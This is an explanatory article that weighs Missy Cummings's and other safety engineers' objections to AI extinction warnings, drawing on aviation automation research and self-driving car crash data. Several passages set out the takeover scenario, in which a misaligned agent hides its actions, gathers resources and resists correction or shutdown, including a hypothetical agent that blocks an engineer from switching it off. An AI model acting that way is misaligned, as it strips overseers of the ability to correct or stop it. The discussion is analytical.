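# Human-factors and automation-safety experts as critics of existential AI risk claims

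## Who are these critics, and what did aviation teach them?

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and err when they work with machines, and how to design for them. System safety is an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Both developed around aircraft and missiles and later spread to cars, hospitals and software. Some of their practitioners now dispute the warning that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They think the danger is more immediate and comes from unreliable software, badly designed supervision and weak regulation.

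Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs the autonomy and robotics center at George Mason University, has dismissed the fear of runaway AI outright. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, leads a school of system safety whose position is harder to classify. In her accident model, STAMP, losses result from inadequate control of a system, not only from broken parts.

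### Two professions built on accidents

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) dates its field to the Second World War, when specialists studied how crews detected signals, read displays and worked controls. They had little chance to rebuild equipment during the war, so the early gains came largely from choosing and training operators. After the war, the specialists began working on design. The society held its first national meeting in Tulsa in 1957. The field draws on psychology, engineering, biomechanics and industrial design, and HFES's *What Is Human Factors and Ergonomics* puts reducing human error first among the field's goals.

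Two studies from the military laboratory at Wright Field, Ohio, set the pattern. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) recounts how Paul Fitts and Richard Jones examined 460 errors that pilots had made with aircraft controls in a 1947 study. *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947) draws on 270 more errors, made in reading instruments, which researchers gathered by asking for a detailed description of a mistake. Fitts and Jones concluded that "pilot error" was often the wrong name for these mistakes, because pilots did the work differently from how others had assumed they would. The remedy was to change the cockpit, for instance with controls that a pilot can tell apart by touch. Accounts of this kind show how an error happens but not how often, because nobody counted the flights without the error and pilots who died could not report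 theirs.

System safety began with unmanned machines. *The History of System Safety* describes aviation's older fly-fix-fly approach, in which engineers designed an aircraft as well as they could, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew it again. This worked for low, slow aircraft but was unacceptable for nuclear weapons. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013) recalls that the US Air Force fielded 71 Atlas F missiles and four blew up in their silos within eighteen months. The Air Force had usually attributed accidents to pilot error, but these missiles had "no pilots to blame", and investigators traced a large share of the losses to design, operations and management. Each engineer had been responsible for the reliability of one component, so problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed.

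This led the discipline to its central distinction, between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, while safety depends on how the parts work together in a particular setting. Leveson's standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing-leg sensors and engine-shutdown software each worked as specified but together destroyed it. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) also points out that a gun is as reliable when fired in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, though less safe. She defines safety as freedom from losses that the people concerned find unacceptable, and a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. Engineers are supposed to look for hazards before any accident, partly because when no losses occur, people conclude that the risk has fallen, though only their perception of it has. Leveson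 made that last point about healthcare, but if it also holds for AI, the lack of a catastrophe so far would not be a reason for comfort.

### Surprise, confusion and complacency

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot had been taking conflicting actions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a team of pilots, engineers and psychologists to find out how widespread the problem was. The team published its findings in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). Pilots repeatedly told the team about automation surprises, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain.

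Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how automation surprises develop. A pilot enters a command that means something other than intended, or the system changes its own behaviour in response to conditions. The pilot then has the wrong idea of what the automation will do. The displays give only a weak hint of this, so crews tend to notice the problem when the aircraft behaves oddly, and by then there may be little time to recover. The danger is greatest when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its operator has an incomplete idea of how it works, and it gives poor feedback about what it will do next.

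Mode confusion, an operator's mistaken belief about which mode an automated system is in, can cause such a surprise. A mode is a setting that changes how the system responds to the same input. Woods and Sarter argue that the resulting errors require both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same action. The FAA's team heard concern about mode awareness for every aircraft type it examined. Training did not solve the problem either. Instructors told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job.

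Automation complacency is reduced monitoring by people who have come to trust an automated system, and it can occur without a confusing display. Cummings described a related effect in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). Her group measured people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator and found that it dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes. The participants did the driving themselves, so the experiment measured fading attention rather than misplaced trust. Still, it gives little reason to expect someone who only monitors an automated system to stay more alert.

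Specialists in this field are persuaded when different kinds of evidence match. Woods and Sarter describe a funnel. In full simulations, coordination between crew and automation visibly breaks down. The same breakdowns occur occasionally in daily operations, usually without harm because skilled people catch them, and a few contribute to accidents. The harmless incidents therefore count as evidence, and the FAA's team looked for them because accident statistics alone were too coarse to show the weak points.

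Woods and Sarter also warned against using their findings to replace "pilot error" with "designer error". They argued that this makes no progress because every such accident has several contributors, each necessary but none sufficient alone.

### What Cummings saw, and what the accident data show

Cummings flew for nine years, during the change from mechanical to computerised aircraft. In her first jet, the A-4, she directly controlled the surfaces that steer the plane. In the F/A-18 Hornet, a computer read the position of her stick and moved the surfaces itself (fly-by-wire). She told Physics Today that in the three years she flew F/A-18s, an average of one person a month died, and every death came from problems between human and machine. She told the podcast The Deep View that combat caused none of the deaths. In a 2021 interview for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, she said people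 she knew had died, and that she also left because fellow pilots were hostile to her as one of the first women selected for the F/A-18. She took a doctorate in systems engineering, spent a decade working on drones and moved on to self-driving cars, and served for a time as safety adviser to the US road safety regulator.

This is Cummings's recollection, and no public count matches it exactly, but it is not implausible. *Military Aircraft Safety* (1998), a report by GAO, which audits for the US Congress, puts deaths in all American military aircraft accidents at 85 in 1995, 116 in 1996 and 76 in 1997. The Navy selected her for the F/A-18 in 1994, so her three years probably overlap with these. Twelve deaths a year would be between a tenth and a sixth of the total, which is a lot for one type of aircraft but less striking if she was counting colleagues on other aircraft too. She doesn't make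 clear which she meant.

Her claim about causes goes further than the records do. *U.S Navy and Marine Corps TACAIR and Rotary Wing Class A Mishaps* (1999), a review of serious accidents to tactical jets and helicopters between 1990 and 1996, attributes over 75% of them at least partly to human error. A Navy officer, Kiggans (2006), gave 80% for the F/A-18 alone in *Unsafe Acts in the Hornet*, an article in the service's safety magazine. Both figures are high but fall short of "always", and "error" is a looser category than Cummings's because it covers both pilots misled by a display and pilots who took foolish risks. Auditors also criticised the inquiries behind such figures because most voting members of an investigating board came from the command that had lost the aircraft, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Critics Say Military Flight Safety Statistics Are Not Yet Airworthy* reported.

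Cummings also points to a well-known graph of aircraft accidents, in which a small bump in the 1980s and 1990s interrupts a long decline. She has said that this bump sent her back to university. The version that Physics Today printed covers commercial, military and larger private aircraft worldwide, and it plots accidents per year, not per flight. Because people were flying more, accidents could have risen in those years while the rate per flight stayed flat or even fell. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) lists 11.2 million flights by Western-built airliners in 1985 and 15.8 million in 1995, a rise of about 40%. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996) found 309 serious accidents in the American armed forces in 1975 and 76 in 1995, though these two figures don't rule out a temporary rise in between.

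Over the longer run, more computerised airliners have had better safety records. Airbus sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology and calculates a ten-year average of fatal accidents for each.

| Generation | In service from | Cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 |
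| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 |

These figures come from Airbus, whose planes made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. Each rate is the last in its series, so the first generation's dates from about 1981 and the fourth's from 2025. Training, regulation and safety culture improved in between, as Airbus acknowledges. Each series also begins only in the tenth year of service, so any spike while crews were still learning a new type is averaged out. The table therefore can't be used to confirm or refute the spike Cummings says she lived through.

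The FAA's team had reached a compatible view in 1996. It wrote that highly automated airliners had generally been safer than the previous generation. Yet pilot error remained a primary cause in roughly 60% of accidents with known causes, and automation had barely changed that share. It had removed some kinds of error but introduced others, some of which killed people. The industry was still working on these new errors when the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) sent the FAA another 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

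Aviation could learn this way because the industry survived each crash and could study it. The warning about extinction concerns a failure that nobody would be alive to investigate, or that nobody would still have the power to correct.

### The extinction warning and four answers to it

The argument for existential risk starts from AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human direction. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their goals, so an agent may end up pursuing something they did not intend, which is called misalignment. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, gathers resources and avoids correction. Operators would notice a weak agent doing this and shut it down, but an agent more capable than its operators might hide what it was doing, resist correction and gain decisive power over them, which is called the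 takeover scenario. The agent need not be conscious or malicious. The argument assumes that capabilities keep growing, that methods of control fail to keep pace, and that people give such systems enough reach to do lasting damage, and critics have disputed each of these assumptions.

Many critics were responding to a much shorter text. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more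 than 350 signatories. Because the statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, it was easy to sign, and critics had to supply the argument they were rejecting.

Some of these critics deny the risk. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He held this view provisionally and said he would seek out people who disagreed.

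Other critics consider existential risk a lower priority than present harms. Ng cites the linguist Emily Bender, who called talk of doom a distraction from discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Someone can hold this view about where attention should go and still think extinction is possible. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, rejected having to choose and asked for action on both present harms and existential risk.

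A safety engineer may treat loss of human control over an AI system as a hazard like any other and trace it through design, supervision and management, without attributing goals to the machine. This is closer to a different theory of how the loss would happen than to a denial of the danger, though it can look like denial to readers who expect talk of an AI takeover.

Finally, people may accept the risk, as the signatories did, which is consistent with both human factors and system safety. One person can also hold more than one of these attitudes. In her 2021 interview, Cummings denied the takeover scenario and immediately named "incompetent AI" as her real worry. Most work in the two professions expresses none of the four attitudes because it deals with problems such as pilots misreading a mode display, not human extinction.

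## What does Missy Cummings say about existential risk?

Cummings's remarks on existential risk are brief, and most appear in works on other subjects, such as self-driving cars or weapons. She describes what she thinks the arguments for existential risk assume in only one paper, a 2026 paper on weapons. Her reasons are spread across her other work, where she explains at greater length why she doubts that AI can reason.

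### Her statements in order

In January 2023, Cummings's university, George Mason University, released a podcast interview with her titled *Missy Cummings* and subtitled "Artificial intelligence is artificial and not intelligent".

Later that year, soon after leaving the US road safety regulator, she wrote *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. She complains that two groups have too much influence on discussions of regulation. One is industry, which has a conflict of interest. The other is "Chicken Littles who claim machines have achieved the ability to outsmart humans", a reference to the folk-tale bird who thinks the sky is falling. She asks for "less hysteria and more education" and calls it irresponsible to demand a ban on AI, or even a pause.

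The essay doesn't mention extinction. Cummings mocks a claim about machines that already exist, whereas the extinction statement of May 2023 made no claim about what current systems could do. Someone could agree with her that no machine of 2023 could outsmart people and still have signed the statement.

She also cites the precedent of IBM's Watson, a question-answering system. Ten years earlier, people had feared that it would soon destroy jobs on a large scale, and some experts wanted to stop training radiologists. The fears did not come true, which she attributes to Watson being good at guessing but having no real knowledge. She thinks language models are no different. The precedent is a fair reason to be wary of forecasters, but a false alarm over one system is weak evidence about what a later one can do.

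Cummings argued in 2025 that governments should prohibit generative AI from controlling any weapon until researchers can predict its hallucinations, or confident false outputs. She made the argument in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper does not discuss existential risk, but it contains her most detailed account of what machines can't do.

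Cummings (2026) addressed existential risk explicitly in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, a February 2026 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss-backed foundation. She wrote of "much wailing and gnashing of teeth" over the existential risks of AI, especially in weapons, and replied that such arguments presume that AI functions as intended and can achieve general or even super intelligence. She added that computer vision is far from functioning as intended and that nobody fully understands all the ways it can fail.

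In an interview Physics Today published on 9 September 2026, Cummings said "There has never been a worse idea" than putting large language models in charge of weapons. She was just as firm about nuclear reactors but did not bring up extinction.

She was harsher on a Chicago radio show a few days later, calling the recent "bluster" over AI "the biggest grift" she had ever seen (Chicago's Morning Answer, *AI Safety Debate Intensifies*, 2026). She said that the technology doesn't do what companies claim and that the companies want a government handout.

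*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes the events she was probably reacting to. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation between labs and countries to "pace" the most advanced AI. A company may hope to profit from government involvement, so the charge of grift could be true of Amodei, but it is a poor explanation of why Coxon would leave.

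### The argument as premises

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Arguments for existential risk presume that AI functions as intended.
2. They also presume that AI can reach general intelligence, roughly human competence across most tasks, or superintelligence, which is far beyond it.
3. AI does not function as intended. Vision systems detect objects that are not there, generative AI invents facts, and nobody knows all the ways in which either can fail.
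4. AI can't reason reliably under uncertainty, as a generally intelligent system would have to.
5. Therefore the arguments for existential risk rest on false presumptions.

The first three premises come from the Geneva paper, and the fourth summarises a theme of all her recent work. She leaves readers to draw the conclusion.

Premise 1 misdescribes the takeover scenario, which begins with AI that does not function as intended. For example, a company might tell an agent to keep a website online, and the agent might block an engineer who tries to switch the agent off, because that would take the site down. The agent would be pursuing its task effectively, but in a way the company did not want.

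Cummings may have meant something narrower. A car that brakes for a shadow fails because it is incompetent, while the agent in the example competently does the wrong thing. The takeover scenario assumes competence, since a system that fails at most of what it tries will not outwit its operators. On this reading, premise 1 is true but adds little to premise 2, and the argument depends on how capable AI can become. Her examples of malfunction are then evidence only against AI's competence, and don't show that a more competent system would do what its developers wanted.

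Her sentence also singles out weapons, and her objection works better against the fear that armies will build autonomous weapons so effective that they make killing on a huge scale easy. That fear depends on the weapons working, which Cummings has good reason to question.

Cummings admits in premise 3 that nobody knows all the ways AI can fail. This weakens her conclusion, because the undiscovered failures may not be minor. She reports in the Geneva paper that developers of self-driving cars had anticipated only the rarer kinds of crash, and that the more common ones emerged after the cars were on the road. Engineers with that experience should expect more failures they didn't foresee.

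The largest gap is between premises 2 and 4. Premise 2 is about what AI can become, but Cummings's evidence is about what AI has done so far. She often limits her claims to the present, saying that higher reasoning is beyond drones "at the current time" and that spatial planning is "currently" beyond generative AI. This gives reason to think that the systems she examined could not have taken over. To show that no AI ever could, she would need to explain why these limits are permanent, and her framework for reasoning is the closest she comes to an explanation.

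### Four levels of reasoning

In the weapons paper, Cummings sorts reasoning into four levels, using a scheme from an article she published in 2014. Each level builds on the one below and handles more uncertainty, which grows when the world no longer matches the system's model of it. She uses a drone as her example throughout.

| Level | What it requires | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Basic control that has become automatic | Keeping balanced in flight |
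| Rule | Following stored procedures | Staying inside a set area and taking pictures |
| Knowledge | Forming and carrying out a plan when no rule fits | Identifying a vehicle correctly and deciding what to do about it |
| Expertise | Judgment and imagination under the greatest uncertainty | Deciding whether to bomb a factory whose purpose is in doubt |

Drones work reliably at the first level because autopilots keep them stable. They mostly work at the second, but can fail when no rule covers the situation. In 2023 a Russian jet flew very close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and the delay in the control link kept its remote operators from stepping in. The US Air Force lost the aircraft. Cummings argues that a drone with knowledge-based reasoning would have changed course, altitude or speed without needing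 a rule.

At the knowledge level, Cummings imagines an autonomous drone that sees a truck and labels it a tank with high confidence, a very common error in computer vision. The mistake may not matter on a reconnaissance flight, but on a bombing mission it could kill the people in the truck.

Her example of the top level comes from the 1991 Gulf War. A sign in English outside an Iraqi plant identified it as a baby milk factory. The United States bombed it, saying the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Whoever decided to bomb it had to consider what the plant had produced before, whether someone could have converted it, and why the sign was in English, with little time and most of the facts unknown.

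Cummings concludes that classic automation and older machine learning have made the lower two levels reliable, but that drones still cannot reach the upper two. She thinks developers who treat a language model as a plug-in brain have mistaken fluent text for knowledge.

Cummings's framework is useful for deciding what to hand over to a machine, but it is less clear that it sets a limit on what AI can do. She defines the third level by whether a system can form and carry out plans towards a goal, usually under high uncertainty. This definition doesn't rule out neural networks, and researchers can test whether a given system meets it. The result may change with the next model.

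Cummings describes AI "learning" as updating probability estimates in ways that engineers prescribe, and those estimates may not match reality when uncertainty is high. People, by contrast, learn from experience and can make a sensible guess with poor information. This difference doesn't establish that only the human way of learning produces good judgment. She would need evidence from performance to show that, and her evidence on language models comes largely from tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

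Her standard of proof partly explains this. She wrote in 2025 that GPT-4 was the most recent model with many published papers on its reasoning, and she refused to count papers on preprint servers, where researchers post work before formal review. Her caution about unreviewed work is understandable, but because models change within months, it also means that her picture of AI will always be out of date and underestimate what AI can do.

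The drone example also doesn't apply well to software that works entirely inside computers. A drone must fly before it can reason about targets, so its levels build on one another. For software, the bottom level is reading and writing text and commands. Cummings similarly says that the core skill of customer service bots is communication. The takeover scenario mostly involves software agents, which could start on harder problems without any of the physical skills that drones and cars need.

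### The risk chart

The same paper charts AI systems on two axes. The vertical axis is safety-criticality, the likelihood of severe injury or death if the system does not work as intended. The horizontal axis is non-determinism, and systems further to the right are less likely to give the same output every time they receive the same input.

Robot vacuum cleaners are at the bottom because they are small and slow, so it hardly matters whether they follow a fixed path or wander at random. Vision software that tracks the pose of someone playing a video game is in the bottom right corner because it is unpredictable but harmless. Software that judges people's feelings straddles the middle line, because a therapy chatbot that misjudges a user can do serious harm. Generative AI in weapons is at the top right, the most dangerous position, and self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft are just below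 it.

People who talk about "AI risk" in general terms tend to miss that the same technique can be harmless in a game and lethal in a weapon. A regulator therefore has to look at the use as well as the software. Cummings uses this point in the Geneva paper to argue against a total ban on AI in weapons, because smart home devices and airliners' route planners may use the same AI.

The chart is less helpful for existential risk. Its vertical axis measures how likely severe injury or death is, not how many people would die, so a system that might kill one pedestrian could occupy the same spot as one that might kill everyone. It also sorts systems by their use, but a general-purpose agent has no single use and may both draft emails and change the settings of a power company's network.

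### Are neural networks non-deterministic by design?

The horizontal axis depends on Cummings's claim that neural networks are non-deterministic and will give a different output on each run, even if the input stays the same. She contrasts them with symbolic AI, in which programmers write out the rules. She repeated the claim to Physics Today, calling neural networks "nondeterministic by design" and giving the example of a language model that answers the same question differently when asked twice.

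Her example is right, but the claim is too broad. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, the network is a long calculation, and the same input leads to the same result. In a language model, that result is a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. A separate step then picks one. If z_i is the score of option i, the usual formula for the probability of picking it is:

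p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature setting. Suppose there are only two options, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1, the model picks the first about 73% of the time, so repeated questions produce different answers. At T = 0.1, it picks the first more than 99.99% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the option with the highest score, which makes the output repeatable in principle.

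In practice, small differences can remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, and a busy server may add them in a different order each time. If two options are almost tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and everything after that word may differ. Engineers can remove this variation too, but doing so usually makes the system somewhat slower.

Cummings is right that the randomness in a chatbot is deliberate, but it comes mainly from the step that picks each word. A vision network that labels objects in a photograph usually has no such step. Randomness is also not limited to neural networks, since a programmer can write it into a simple set of rules, as in her example of the wandering vacuum cleaner.

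Her IEEE Spectrum essay describes the problem more accurately. She notes that a self-driving car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun, and that changing the order of words in a prompt changes a language model's reply. In both cases, a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. Such a system can be perfectly repeatable and still surprise its operators, because nobody can test it under every condition. She partly concedes this in the weapons paper, where she suggests that more quantitative estimates of uncertainty could replace determinism on the axis.

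Most of Cummings's advice about testing still holds if the axis is relabelled "unpredictability". Determinism does not guarantee safety, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander showed. The correction also makes little difference to the takeover scenario, because a system whose wording varies between runs can still pursue the same goal in each, much as a chess player may choose different openings and try to win every game.

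### Does unreliability make a system less dangerous?

Cummings's argument depends on unreliable AI being less dangerous, at least when it comes to takeover. This is partly true for long plans. If a takeover required 50 steps in a row, and a system had an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete the whole plan about once in 200 attempts. Its failures would also give people a chance to notice and respond.

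That protection disappears quickly as systems improve. At a 99% success rate per step, the same plan succeeds about 60% of the time. The protection also shrinks if the system can notice a mistake and try again, so it matters whether Cummings is right in one of her less prominent claims, that generative AI cannot verify whether it has carried out a task correctly. She acknowledged in the 2025 paper that researchers disagreed about this, but stated it without that qualification in the 2026 Geneva paper. If she is right, long plans should usually fail because errors accumulate, but if she is wrong, even a fairly high error rate at each step may not stop many of them.

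An unreliable AI system can still do great harm if a single mistake is enough. A drone can mistake a truck for a tank without having a hidden goal or a long plan. If an army connected such a system to nuclear weapons, one false detection could contribute to an enormous disaster. Cummings has not called this an existential risk, but her warnings about language models in weapons point towards such a danger. Her premise 1 leaves out this danger because it arises only when AI does not function as intended.

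A system may also be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. The takeover scenario concerns AI that is good at its tasks but bad at staying within the limits its operators set. Arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases are evidence about how well a model performs its tasks. They don't show that it will stay within its limits, and if anything, a developer who can't get a model to stick to the facts has some reason to doubt that it will follow its instructions.

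### Price's objection and the aviation target

Even if Cummings is right that AI will probably not become capable enough for a takeover, the philosopher Huw Price would say that "probably" is not good enough. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and he does not mention Cummings, but his principle applies to her argument too.

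Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of one in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100 launches.

Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. He assumes 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. Engineers usually quote the design target for airliners as one in a billion per flight hour for any failure condition that would be catastrophic. At that rate, an aircraft flying continuously would have such a failure about once in 114,000 years.

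Cummings has not put a number on her doubts, but a hypothetical example shows how demanding Price's limit is. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will never be capable of a takeover, and who thinks the chance of extinction would be 10% if it were, still puts the risk at one in 1,000. That is 10,000 times Price's limit. To get below the limit with the same 10%, the person would have to be more than 99.9999% sure, and nobody could be that confident on the basis of crash reports and tests of GPT-4.

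Price also warns that people who raise new risks often face attacks on their character and motives, and says institutions should filter these out unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. The remark about a grift is an attack of this kind. Almost everyone in this dispute has some interest in it, but those interests don't show who is right. Price used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cummings discloses in the weapons paper that the US Navy's research office partly funded it and that she advised a privacy committee at Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

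Price's comparison is hard to apply to AI because aviation measures risk per flight or per flight hour, and AI has no obvious equivalent. One in 10 million per model is a very different limit from one in 10 million per year or per century. If the limit shrinks in proportion to the number of lives at stake, NASA's one in 100,000 for a crew of seven becomes about one in a hundred trillion for eight billion people. No new technology could demonstrably meet that standard, so we can't use the principle alone to decide which of many imaginable disasters deserve attention.

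The best answer Cummings could give starts with how engineers arrive at one in a billion. They can't observe such a rate directly, so they list the ways a system can fail, estimate how often each part fails, and add backups. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This method works only when engineers know the failure modes and have good evidence that the failures are independent. Cummings's central complaint about neural networks is that nobody has that knowledge. If she is right, nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment unsupported by this kind of analysis.

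In that situation a safety engineer withholds approval until the developer can show how the system fails. Cummings asked for this with weapons, even though she acknowledged that there was no public data on generative AI in them. She put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to deploy the technology, without waiting for a disaster. So in her own field she already follows something close to Price's principle. She could add that engineers can't test a fear of takeover until someone turns it into specific failures.

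But this answer would require her to stop dismissing existential risk, because it makes little sense to call people hysterical for worrying about a risk nobody can calculate. Her rule also leaves a gap. It applies to systems whose failure could directly or indirectly injure or kill someone, and her examples are weapons, vehicles and medicine. It would cover a company still testing a general-purpose agent on its own computers only if a regulator read "indirectly" very broadly, but a takeover could begin during that testing, before the company sought approval to deploy the agent.

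## What does the record of self-driving cars show about other AI?

Cummings bases her doubts about AI more on self-driving cars than on chatbots. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator she once advised, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Few other uses of AI have such a public record of failure, and she uses this one to predict how AI will fail elsewhere.

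### Four kinds of crash

In her Geneva paper, Cummings sorts self-driving car crashes in California into four categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind runs into it |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | A driver who has just parked opens a door into traffic |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate, or drives into a flooded road |
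| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but takes a path that makes the rider crash into it |

The percentages come from *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, a 2024 paper by Cummings and B. Bauchwitz. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), they examined more than 200 crashes of cars run by Cruise, Waymo and Zoox between December 2021 and November 2023. The Geneva paper, however, labels them as crashes from 2023. Since 7% of 200 is about 14 crashes, the order of the two smallest categories could easily be due to chance.

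Much of their material came from the companies' own reports to NHTSA. A company has little reason to report that its car braked for nothing, and nearly all the reports contain redactions, so researchers have to judge the cause of a car's behavior from a partial account. The word "possible" in the largest category reflects this uncertainty.

The categories also don't indicate who was at fault. Bad decisions by human drivers were the main factor in the crashes involving unexpected actions, but Cummings and Bauchwitz still count many of these crashes as failures of the self-driving car, because a competent driver expects such mistakes. For instance, a self-driving car might detect another car backing out of a driveway but neither slow down nor honk.

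### Phantom braking

Phantom braking is hard braking for an obstacle that doesn't exist. Cummings calls the false detection behind it a hallucination. A vision system typically gives each thing it detects a confidence score, and engineers choose how high the score must be before the car brakes. A lower threshold makes the car miss fewer pedestrians but brake for more shadows. Five false detections for every missed object may therefore partly reflect a sensible preference for the less deadly mistake.

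The problem also affects consumer cars. In her IEEE Spectrum essay, Cummings writes that by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in two Tesla models. Nobody has established the cause, though shadows and low sun are possibilities, and she says there is no known solution. At city speeds the damage is usually slight. She told Land Line that she worries more about driverless trucks, which could jackknife if they braked like this on a highway.

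The evidence that phantom braking causes half of self-driving cars' crashes is weaker. Cummings infers it largely from how often other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind, which happens in about 50% of their crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021), which she cites for the human figure, puts the share for automated cars in California even higher, at 73%. But being hit from behind doesn't by itself show that a car braked for no reason, because a careless driver can also hit a car waiting at a red light.

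*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), analysed reports of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. In 58% of the crashes, the automated vehicle was stationary. Some of those cars may have just braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, but many were probably stopped in ordinary traffic.

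A high share of rear-end crashes also doesn't mean a high rate of them. Teoh and colleagues found 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars serious enough to report to the police. In 13 of them, or 20%, the only other vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, compared with 11% for human drivers in the same areas. But the Waymos were hit this way 0.26 times per million miles, and the human-driven vehicles 0.43 times. Waymo's share was higher because its rate of other crashes was even further below the human rate.

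Cummings wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars appeared to have rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of cars driven by people. She was probably comparing the share of crashes that were rear-end collisions, since Land Line's account of her research also describes "nearly half of all crashes" as twice the human rate. Thirteen crashes are too few to prove that Waymo does better than people on this measure, but enough to make a rate twice that of people very unlikely.

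### The Cruise crash

Cummings's main example of an unexpected action is a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) builds a single timeline from that analysis and a law firm's inquiry. Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

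A Cruise car without a driver or passengers and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the street ahead of them against the signal. The times below are in seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | What happened | What the Cruise car did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crossed the Cruise car's lane | Tracked her, predicted that she would be clear in time, and sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
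| −4.8 | She was about to stop in front of the Nissan | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph | Recorded the impact on camera and kept going at about 18 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane | Kept going, while its software identified her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | She was lying in its path | Braked and steered because something was occupying the road |
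| 0 | Its front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | Registered a collision on its side |
| +1.8 | She was underneath the car | Stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then set off to pull over |
| +5.8 | It was dragging her | Detected a mismatch in how its wheels were turning and began to stop |
| +8.8 | It had dragged her about 20 feet | Came to rest |

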